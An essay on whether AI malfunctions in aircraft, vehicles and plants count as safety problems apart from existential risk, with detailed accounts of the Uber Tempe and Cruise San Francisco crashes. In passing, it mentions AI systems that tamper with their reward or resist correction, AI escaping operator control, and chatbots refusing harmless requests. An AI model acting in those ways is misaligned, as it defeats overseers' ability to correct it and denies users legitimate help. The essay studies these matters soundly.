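# AI failures in aircraft, vehicles and power plants as safety problems, without any premise about existential risk

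## The question and the three positions

Engineers have long treated aircraft, road vehicles and power plants as systems in which a fault can kill. Some of the software in and around them now comes from machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of written rules, and these programs sometimes fail. Much of the public argument about "AI safety" concerns a larger danger, that a future AI might wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it, and it is unclear where the smaller failures fit in that argument. Are they safety problems in their own right, and may governments regulate them, even if the larger danger never materialises?

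### An invented crash

Suppose an airliner with 150 people aboard is landing in rain at dusk. A camera in the nose feeds a neural network, which locates the runway in each image, and the autopilot steers by the result. Wet tarmac and the lights of a nearby building site produce images unlike any in the network's training data. The network places the runway well to the left of its true position and assigns that answer high confidence. No alarm sounds, and the aircraft crashes. Nobody tampered with anything, and every other part of the aircraft worked as designed.

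Investigators would ask about the lights, the training images and what the crew could see, and their findings would explain the crash. But no one would need those findings, or a forecast about superintelligent machines, to call the crash a safety problem.

The case is hypothetical because airliners do not yet land this way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* describes AI that plans routes, predicts maintenance and inspects airframes but rarely controls the aircraft. Airliners can already land automatically in some conditions, given certified equipment, a suitable airport and a trained crew. Airbus is investigating a camera-based aid for remote airfields and for places where satellite navigation is unreliable. Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas* describes the aid as still in the research phase when Airbus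 presented it around the VivaTech fair in 2026. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed guidance that extends to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

Small aircraft have come closer to the invented case. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe a system that the Swiss company Daedalean studied jointly with the US Federal Aviation Administration. In March 2021 they flew it in Florida on a Cessna 182, making eighteen approaches over two flights. It generally performed well, but on the first flight the guidance dropped out for a while during two approaches, and on the second flight it was slightly off because a runway database held wrong data. The system did not yet have the monitoring that should have warned of either fault.

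Their report also contains a functional hazard analysis, a standard exercise in which engineers list the ways each function could fail and grade the consequences. One entry, wrong landing guidance that goes undetected, is close to the invented crash. Balduzzi and colleagues grade this failure "major" when a pilot uses the system as advice in daylight and clear weather, since the pilot will see the error and correct the approach. The same failure becomes "catastrophic" in a fully autonomous landing, which they include only as an example, because the aircraft may fly into the ground and people may die. The required rigour of development then rises from level C to level A, the strictest. The grading does not depend on any risk to humanity as a whole, and it applies here to a four-seat aircraft.

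### Terms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious physical damage. In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), the computer scientist John Knight lists medical care, commercial aircraft, nuclear power and weapons as the traditional examples, but he defines the category by the consequences of failure, among which he also includes heavy economic loss. By this test, ambulance dispatch is safety-critical too. When London's ambulance service switched to computer-aided dispatch in October 1992, the system became practically unusable as demand rose during the day, and Knight thinks there is good reason to believe that people died or were injured because of the delays.

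An AI component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certifiers of ordinary aviation software trace each function back to a written requirement, but for a trained model they must also assess the data and the validation methods. How dangerous an AI component is depends on what it controls. A model that proposes crew schedules and a model that steers the aircraft may use similar mathematics, but only the steering model can crash the aircraft.

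The remaining terms concern the size of the harm. A narrow failure is a malfunction of an AI component in one task or system that causes limited harm, from which humanity can recover. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), the consequences of failures in narrow systems can be dire and still be limited in scope. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that falls short of ending humanity, often defined in law by a number of deaths or a sum of damage. Aviation uses the word differently, and a single light aircraft can suffer a "catastrophic" failure. Narrow failures and catastrophic risks can overlap, since one malfunction in one system could kill enough people to pass a low threshold.

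An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, reached the idea by sorting risks according to how many people they threaten (a person, a locality or all of humankind) and whether the victims can recover. Existential risks are both global and "terminal". The same grid lists a fatal car crash as a personal terminal risk, and the invented air crash is terminal for the people it kills but far from global. Bostrom adds that calling a global risk "endurable" does not make it acceptable or minor.

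### Three questions that come apart

Calling the crash a safety problem does not settle whether such failures justify oversight, meaning binding outside checks such as certification, inspection, incident reporting, recall or licence suspension. It also does not settle how much priority they deserve compared with everything else people could work on.

A harm can count as a safety problem without justifying oversight. Someone who builds a robot arm that learns, and works alone with it in a locked workshop, has a safety problem, possibly a serious one, but the state may reasonably decide not to intervene because nobody else is exposed. Oversight can also exist where safety is not at stake, as when tax authorities audit accounts.

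Unlike the other two questions, the question of priority requires comparing causes. A funder who agrees that the crash matters must still decide whether to spend the next million dollars on landing systems, malaria or pandemic preparedness. That decision depends on how much harm the money would prevent in each area and who is already funding it. A low ranking does not change the answers to the other two questions, just as health inspectors still close filthy kitchens even though heart disease kills far more people than restaurant food poisoning.

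The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) rely on this separation in *What Is AI Safety?*. Among several competing definitions, they favour a broad one, on which AI safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. An obvious worry is that so broad a field would neglect the largest harms. They reply that work on catastrophic harm would still come first wherever it does more to reduce harm, but would no longer come first automatically. They suspect that it often would not come first, though one can accept their definition without sharing that suspicion.

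### The ordinary-harm argument

With the questions apart, the argument for treating failures like the air crash as a public concern is short.

1. AI components in safety-critical systems can fail in ways that kill or injure people.
2. Preventing unacceptable physical harm is what safety work is for.
3. People exposed to such failures often cannot judge the risk or refuse it.
4. So the state has good reason to impose outside checks on these systems.

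The first premise is a factual claim. An invented crash cannot establish it, though the Daedalean hazard analysis at least shows engineers planning for that failure. The premise about safety work concerns what the word "safety" means, and it depends on the term "unacceptable". No aircraft flies at zero risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Together, the two premises classify the crash as a safety problem, but they do not yet involve the state.

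The premise about exposure supports the case for outside checks. A passenger cannot inspect the network's training images and may not know that the aircraft has a network, and a family living under the approach path did not even buy a ticket. But the conclusion also requires a premise missing from the list, that outside checks would reduce the risk enough to justify their cost. This is easy to grant for airliners but much less obvious for a warehouse robot that can bruise a shin, so a critic can accept all three premises and still dispute the conclusion for such a robot.

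None of the premises is about extinction. They would all hold even if no AI could ever endanger humanity, and they would also hold if the chance of extinction were one in ten. At those odds the case for working on something other than runway cameras would be much stronger, but the argument contains no premise about which problems should take priority.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, gives a version aimed at lawmakers. Legislation can target specific, observable failures without requiring legislators to decide which scenarios about superintelligence are credible. Kasirzadeh observes that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can agree that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits. The paper's models are aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, which use redundancy, continuous monitoring and rules that change as evidence comes in. Kasirzadeh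 also says that extinction from superintelligent AI should not be treated as the only or the most urgent cause for AI policy. The claim about urgency is a claim about priority, and it needs support beyond the four numbered lines.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, helped to set the field's early technical agenda. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals, but the paper argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

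It then sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, the right objective may be impractical to check often, or the system may act badly despite a right objective because its training data were poor or insufficient. The invented crash belongs to the third group, specifically to distribution shift, in which the conditions an AI component meets in use differ from those it met in training. In one of the paper's own examples, an autonomous agent overloads the power grid because it wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of power.

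In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues called small-scale accidents a "very concrete threat" once machine learning controls industrial processes and health systems. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge but thought it prudent to prepare for them, so the paper doesn't argue against worrying about powerful AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original paper's problems with real deployments to look for what such frameworks leave out.

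Much of the later research has stayed close to ordinary failures. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from searches that closed in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual inputs. The search terms included "robust", which would bring in papers of that kind, and the review excluded the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The count is good evidence that there is a lot of this research, but not evidence of what researchers should care about most.

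The 2016 paper also listed security and abuse as separate topics, and they can be kept separate in the ordinary-harm argument too. If someone paints false markings on a runway to fool the camera, the resulting crash is an attack, and it raises questions about policing and defence that a malfunction does not. The same weakness in a network may well make both attacks and malfunctions possible, but the argument depends only on malfunctions, and the subject here is limited to accidents and malfunctions.

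### The two rival positions

People who hold the catastrophic-risk position would argue, roughly, that new rules for AI should concentrate on harms too large for existing institutions to handle, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or a system that escapes its operators' control. In their view, aviation authorities and courts already know how to deal with crashes, and both improve by learning from each one, but a disaster on the largest scale may leave no chance to learn. They can hold this view about where new law and research should go without denying that an air crash is a safety problem.

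The existential-only view is stricter. It holds that efforts to make AI safe should count only so far as they reduce existential risk, because extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent every generation that might have followed, and no other harm comes close to a loss of that size. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page quotes Bostrom's well-known statement that for standard utilitarians, priorities "one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. People with other moral views may not accept this ranking.

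Bostrom's sentence is about priorities. Someone who agrees with it can accept every premise about the airliner, and even want regulators to certify its landing system, while declining to spend any time on the problem. Someone who claims that the crash is not a safety problem at all would need a different argument, about what "safety" means.

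## What "safety" means in engineering and in AI research

Engineers had a working meaning for "safety" long before anyone applied the word to AI, and the invented air crash is clearly a safety problem under that meaning. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define safety in Guide 51, which they write for the committees that draft safety standards. The third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The wording has changed little since the first edition, which used "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

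ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they recommend writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Which risks count as tolerable depends on society's current values, cost and what engineers can achieve, so the limit can become stricter as technology improves. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on electrical storage systems in the IEC's online vocabulary, has nearly the same definition, with the limit of tolerable risk decided case by case. Regulators often express that limit as a number, but the definition includes no figure and no minimum number of victims.

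The US military's definition is stricter. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard MIL-STD-882E, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness or damage. No armoured vehicle could meet that definition literally, so in practice engineers must find the hazards, grade each one by severity and probability, and reduce the risk to a level that a designated official will accept. A hazard that could kill one person gets the top severity grade, "catastrophic", as does one that could cause losses of $10 million or more. The next grade, "critical", includes hazards that could put three people in hospital. An item is safety-critical if it could lead to a mishap in either grade.

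The highest grade on the severity scale is "catastrophic". It would apply equally to a fault that could kill one mechanic and a fault that could kill everyone on Earth, so anyone who cares mainly about extinction may reasonably find the scale too coarse at the top. That objection concerns which hazards should take priority, not which ones count as safety problems. The scale includes even injuries that don't cause anyone to miss a day of work.

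### Reliability is a different property

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has written on accidents and software for decades, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety and reliability are distinct, and that a system can have either without the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning events that bring an unplanned and unacceptable loss. The distinction matters here because a sceptic could object that the crash shows only that a product was unreliable.

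Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, gives the example of a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, when catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls as specified, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere. No component had failed, and a more dependable computer would have done the same thing. Opening the water valve before the catalyst valve would have prevented the accident.

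Behaviour can also be unreliable and safe, and the clearest cases involve people. Operators who depart from the written procedure are unreliable by definition, yet they have often prevented accidents by doing so, because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. The serious accident at the American nuclear plant Three Mile Island in 1979 happened partly because operators followed their training. Machines can also be unreliable and safe if they fail into a harmless state. A landing aid that gave up on one approach in five would be a poor product, but it need not hurt anyone if it returned control to a pilot who could see the runway. However, Leveson notes that while a nuclear plant can rely on shutdown as a main safety measure, an aircraft in flight does not always have that option.

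In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations, and not of its components. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them, and the open car deck had no dividers to hold back the water. Yet a sister ship had made the same crossing with its doors open a few years earlier without incident.

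Similarly, nobody can fully judge whether the runway network is safe without knowing the aircraft around it. If the autopilot compares the network's output with a second source and breaks off the landing when they disagree, a wrong output about a wet runway wastes some fuel. In the invented crash, nothing made that comparison. The Daedalean hazard analysis also graded wrong guidance according to whether a pilot was watching.

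Reliability is always relative to requirements and assumed conditions. When a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, nobody says that the brakes failed, because no one designed them to stop the car in that distance. Similarly, if the designers of the runway network had specified it only for dry tarmac in daylight, the landing in rain at dusk would have been outside its conditions, and the crash would not have made the network unreliable. The same crash would have been a reliability failure if they had specified it for all weathers. It was a safety failure under either specification, because 150 people were in an accident.

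Reliability still matters under Leveson's distinction. Makers of commercial aircraft set a reliability target for each component so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's failure rate, and Leveson accepts that this approach has worked. It has worked partly because aircraft designs change slowly, which lets engineers learn from past accidents. When fly-by-wire controls and electronic cockpit displays were introduced, accident rates rose on the aircraft that had them, and pilots began making different kinds of error. AI components are a larger change than either, so it is risky to assume that reliable parts will make a safe aircraft.

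### Three conceptions of AI safety

AI researchers adopted the word "safety" without agreeing on what it covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three conceptions of the field. They favour the broad Safety Conception, which counts work as AI safety if it aims to reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, and work belongs to it to the extent that it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

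The difference shows when one asks which projects each conception would admit:

| Conception | Making a runway network robust to odd lighting | Theory of whether intelligent agents tend to seek power | Measuring bias in a hiring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to reduce harm |
| Catastrophic | Only if it also helps with future catastrophes | Yes | No |
| Engineering | Yes | No | Only if it uses engineering methods |

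Many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the same people often work with a narrower one. They borrow a distinction between a manifest concept, which people take themselves to be using, and an operative concept, which governs how they apply the word. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, began with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Where the concept's boundary is drawn affects who gets funding, which papers researchers read and whom governments consult.

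The two philosophers choose between the conceptions by asking what a concept of AI safety is for. They decide that it should explain what makes the field's central research programmes parts of one field, and help to reduce the harm AI does.

The Catastrophic Conception explains the core of AI safety research poorly. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as testing a model against hostile inputs have no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text, and this shared cause is harder to see if we separate large harms from small ones. The Engineering Conception also excludes too much, since philosophical work on power-seeking and proposals for licensing large models do not use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold more generally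 that any narrower conception would lose connections of this kind, and that any wider one would include projects with nothing in common.

For the practical purpose, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception. In the community that follows the Safety Conception, funders rank projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and governments choose advisers the same way. The other two communities exclude some useful projects and experts before comparing their merits. Restricting the field to future catastrophes causes further problems. Work on existing systems is easier to do and to check, but under the Catastrophic Conception it counts only if it comes with an argument that its lessons will carry over to future systems. If two papers reported similar experiments, only the one whose writers already think in terms of future catastrophe would be likely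 to include that argument. A developer could also talk a great deal about safety while resisting rules on the products it now sells.

### Is "any harm from AI" too wide?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that their conception of safety is too broad to be meaningful, and they reply with examples of research it excludes. Research on whether an algorithm's power over people is legitimate need not concern harm. The same is true of work on compensating people whom an AI system has already wronged, which aims at justice, and work on new forms of political representation, which aims at making life better.

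The definition still covers a great deal, including pollution from data centres and the use of artists' pictures without consent. A field of "chemical safety" could likewise be defined as all work that aims to prevent harm from chemicals. It would have a real unity, but it would include bomb disposal, toxicology and drug policy, whose practitioners have little reason to attend the same conferences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini need the shared causes they point to in order to show that AI safety is different, and these are stronger in some places than in others. Distribution shift can affect both a runway network and a medical classifier, but it is harder to see what either has in common with a dispute over artists' rights.

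The ordinary-harm argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Guide 51 defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment, which is narrower than the philosophers' "any harm", but the air crash meets both definitions. Someone could reject the Safety Conception as too broad, leave hiring bias to a different field, and still classify every fatal malfunction of an AI component as a safety problem.

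The worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe is more practical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the most effective work would still come first, which is correct for the community they stipulate, one that ranks projects purely on merit. Real funders also like results they can measure, and the philosophers themselves say that work on existing systems is easier to assess. A broad field could therefore drift towards tractable problems without anyone deciding that catastrophe matters less. A narrow field has its own bias, and their argument leaves the practical question open because it does not compare the two imperfect communities.

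### What researchers have published

Another way to approach the boundary is to look at existing research. For their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic literature. They looked for papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for the stages of a system's life from design to removal. Removing duplicates left 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by snowball sampling, following citations outward from eleven influential papers. Screening abstracts and then full texts left 383 papers, about one in seven.

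They sorted the risks that these papers address into eight types. From the most common to the least common, they are:

1. Noise and outliers: the model misjudges corrupted, mislabelled or unusual inputs.
2. Lack of monitoring: nobody can see well enough what the system is doing, or why.
3. System misspecification: the designers misunderstood what the system was for, or built an unsuitable model.
4. Lack of control enforcement: the system's goals depart from what people want.
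5. Unsafe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error does damage while trying things out.
6. Adversarial attacks: someone doctors the inputs or poisons the training data.
7. Non-stationary distributions: conditions change after training.
8. Undesirable behaviour: for example, a system tampers with its own reward signal or resists correction.

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Non-stationary distributions come seventh, but distribution shift, the fault in the invented crash, may be studied more often than that ranking suggests because the categories overlap. For example, one paper that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list under noise and outliers is about detecting inputs unlike the training data. The runway network's failure could go under either noise and outliers or non-stationary distributions.

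The review supports the claim that "safe AI" already has an everyday technical meaning, but less strongly than the totals suggest. Papers had to state a need for safe AI among their motives, which is an easy criterion to meet. A method for classifying images with noisy labels, for example, may be as useful to an advertiser as to an aircraft maker. The November 2023 cut-off also excludes the three years of very fast growth in AI that followed.

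The reviewers also excluded papers that were specific to one application domain and offered no broader lesson for AI safety. This rule was sensible for a review of general methods, but a study of runway detection alone, or of fault detection in one kind of power plant, would probably not be among the 383 papers. The count therefore leaves out much of the research closest to the failures discussed here, so it cannot show whether that research belongs to AI safety. The rule may also partly explain why Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found relatively little real-world testing of AI with a physical body.

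### The case for a separate term

Some of the researchers most concerned about extinction agree that a crash is a safety problem, and for that reason they want a different name for their own subject. Critch and Krueger (2020) call it "existential safety" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wrote that the AI in use at the time posed no existential risk but did present safety issues, such as the danger of autonomous vehicles to individual lives. A solution to that problem might help with existential safety if it still works on far more capable systems, but otherwise it may give people a false sense of security.

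In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch treats AI safety as covering self-driving cars as well as superintelligent systems, and calls existential safety "an extreme special case with unique challenges". Critch then scores research areas out of ten by how much they help with existential safety. Robustness to changed conditions, which helps prevent crashes, receives one point, while work on understanding the inside of models receives eight. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, but there is an argument for the low one. Companies cannot sell products that break down outside the laboratory, so they have a strong incentive to pay for robustness. If that is right, someone who funds "AI safety" to prevent extinction could easily pay for work that industry would have done anyway, and a more exact label would help them avoid this.

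Other organisations have taken up the term, including the Future of Life Institute. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research into the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and into which kinds of research could make one less likely. A project on runway cameras would meet this definition only if it had some connection to that risk.

Another concern is dilution, which has been raised about the related term "alignment", usually meaning getting an AI system to do what people want. The researcher Paul Christiano worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that annoyed users would turn against the whole idea of alignment. Casper, replying in December 2022, did not dispute that prediction but objected to treating work on existential risk as separate from near-term work.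 "Safety" could suffer in the same way if people came to associate it with chatbots that refuse harmless requests. Applying the word to fatal crashes seems much less likely to damage its reputation.

It is harder to judge whether existential work needs different methods. The need to get things right the first time does not by itself separate existential safety from engineering. The simplest argument for different methods is that engineers learn from accidents and nobody can learn from extinction, but engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. Within 18 months of the American Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four of the 71 had blown up in their silos. Leveson recounts that the defence department came to see the usual routine of flying, crashing and fixing as too costly, and for nuclear weapons as unacceptable. System safety, which looks for hazards before anything has gone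 wrong, grew out of those programmes.

Much of the research also overlaps with work on existential risk. Hendrycks helped write an agenda of machine-learning safety problems for academics, and he and a co-author later discussed many of the same problems in terms of existential risk. Still, hazard analysis works best when engineers can say what the system is supposed to do and list the ways it might go wrong. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who oppose a separate discipline, concede that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI agents.

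Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their case applies to any attempt to split off a discipline devoted to existential risk, whatever its name. But a separate name need not cause such a split. Critch treats existential safety as part of AI safety, much as cancer research is part of medicine, which is compatible with the Safety Conception. The two sides' main disagreement would be over institutions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to share conferences, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. One can reject that advice and still use "AI safety" for the whole range of harms.

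### The renamed institutes

In 2025 two governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose stated concerns include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had cited the American institute's earlier statement of purpose, which referred generally to the risks of advanced AI, as a sign that something like the Safety Conception was common.

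Official usage thus moved away from the broad sense of "safety", though more towards security threats than extinction. Both changes were political decisions about what two offices should work on, so they are weak evidence about what the word ought to mean. Neither office certified aircraft or recalled cars under its old name. The agencies that do such work, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, still have "safety" in their names.

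## How AI components fail in physical systems

Software that steers an aircraft or brakes a car works in a control loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, perception software turns the measurements into a description of what is there, decision software chooses an action, and actuators such as brakes or tail surfaces carry it out. The sensors then measure the result and the loop repeats, usually many times a second. The system normally also has a fallback, often a person who should take over when the software can't handle a situation. AI can do any of the software's work, but it is most often used for perception.

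In the hypothetical air crash, perception failed and nothing else in the loop corrected the error, whereas several parts of the loop failed together in the real accidents below.

### The loop, step by step

A sensor that has drifted out of calibration, iced over or lost a part often keeps sending readings on time and in the right format. Software that has nothing to compare those readings with will use them as if they were correct. A second sensor allows the software to detect a disagreement, but not to identify which reading is wrong. A third allows it to reject the reading that disagrees with the other two. Engineers have to program these comparisons, and extra sensors help little when one cause affects them all, as when low sun blinds every camera on the front of a car.

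Perception can fail even when every sensor works. A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers on the training examples are mostly right, but this does little to determine its answers on inputs unlike those examples. Such a difference between training and use, called distribution shift, can come from fog, a new building site, or electric scooters that reached the city after engineers collected the training data. The network's confidence is a poor warning of this, because a typical classifier divides a fixed total of confidence among the categories on its list. If the list is "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", a mattress falling off a lorry still gets a score for each, and one of those scores may be high. Designers can add an "other" category, but then they must decide what the vehicle should do about an object it can't identify.

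Decision software can choose badly even with a correct description of the scene if its designers left something important out of its objective. Suppose a car's designers penalise hard braking to give a smooth ride, and the objective counts whether a crash happens but not how fast the car is going. A crash at 40 mph then scores the same as one at 15 mph, so once a crash is certain, the software scores better by not braking hard. Rules that people write by hand can have the same kind of gap, and the rule that froze the English chemical reactor's valves had one.

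Machinery takes time to respond after an AI component makes a decision. A car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 45 mph, about 20 metres per second, with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the distance is about 29 metres. Each second of delay before braking adds another 20 metres, so a correct decision can come too late to prevent a collision.

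A person who has to take over from the software also needs time to react. In an accident analysis that Cruise (2024) made public, the engineering consultancy Exponent cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expected, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Braking then takes more time. These figures assume that the driver is watching the road, which automation makes less likely. People who supervise a machine through hundreds of uneventful hours tend to stop paying attention, an effect that safety specialists call automation complacency. A handover therefore works only if the person is alert, can tell that the software is failing and still has a few seconds left.

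### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

At 9:58 on a dry evening, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline, in which most of the classifications come from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

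| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
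| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The Uber test car's sensors worked. Its radar detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away, and the system reported no faults during the trip. Uber's test cars had also driven that route about 50,000 times.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. Each time it changed an object's label, it discarded the past positions, so although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software recorded her as a series of new objects with no history. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the software might still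 have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. The design defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt increase in braking. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently without need. No alert sounded when the delay began.

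The car was then doing 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres from her, but stopping from that speed at the permitted braking limit takes about 27 metres. When the second was up, the car still could not avoid her within that limit, and the system was not designed to brake fully just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The software checked whether braking could prevent the crash but did not account for how much harm the crash would do, which is an example of the omitted objective described earlier.

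The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The operator had looked down towards her phone 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds at a stretch. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them. As Fortune (2019) reported, it had also cut its crews to a single operator less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division.

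The Tempe crash was a failure of the automated system as well as a case of distracted driving. Uber put the operator in the car because it expected the system to fail, and the system had more than four seconds of data on Herzberg before it treated her as a danger. Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible because the radar had detected her by then.

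### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, drove through the junction of Fifth and Market Streets with no operator inside. Cruise later hired Exponent to investigate the car's behaviour and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. Both firms relied largely on Cruise's data and staff, although Cruise published findings that embarrassed it.

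A pedestrian crossed against the signal and paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The Cruise software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could collide, but it did not plan for what a collision might do, such as throw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, which was the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

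Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, so the first impact is weak evidence against the software. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not work out by how much.

The more important failure came after the impact. The collision software used the object's latest known position to determine where the car had been struck. The pedestrian was lying so low that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again less than a tenth of a second later, with her underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the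 edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the place as somewhere to stop.

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her body's resistance set off the traction control, and one rear wheel began to turn out of step with the others. The software treated this mismatch as a fault in the car and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent judged that an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

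The dragging resulted from an error in the woman's recorded position, combined with the bad map and a rule that sends a car out of traffic after a minor collision. That rule is sensible in most collisions, but its designers had not provided a reliable check that nobody was under the car. Exponent's findings only partly support distribution shift as an explanation, although few training sets can contain many people lying under a front bumper. Mislabelling did not cause the dragging, because the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person.

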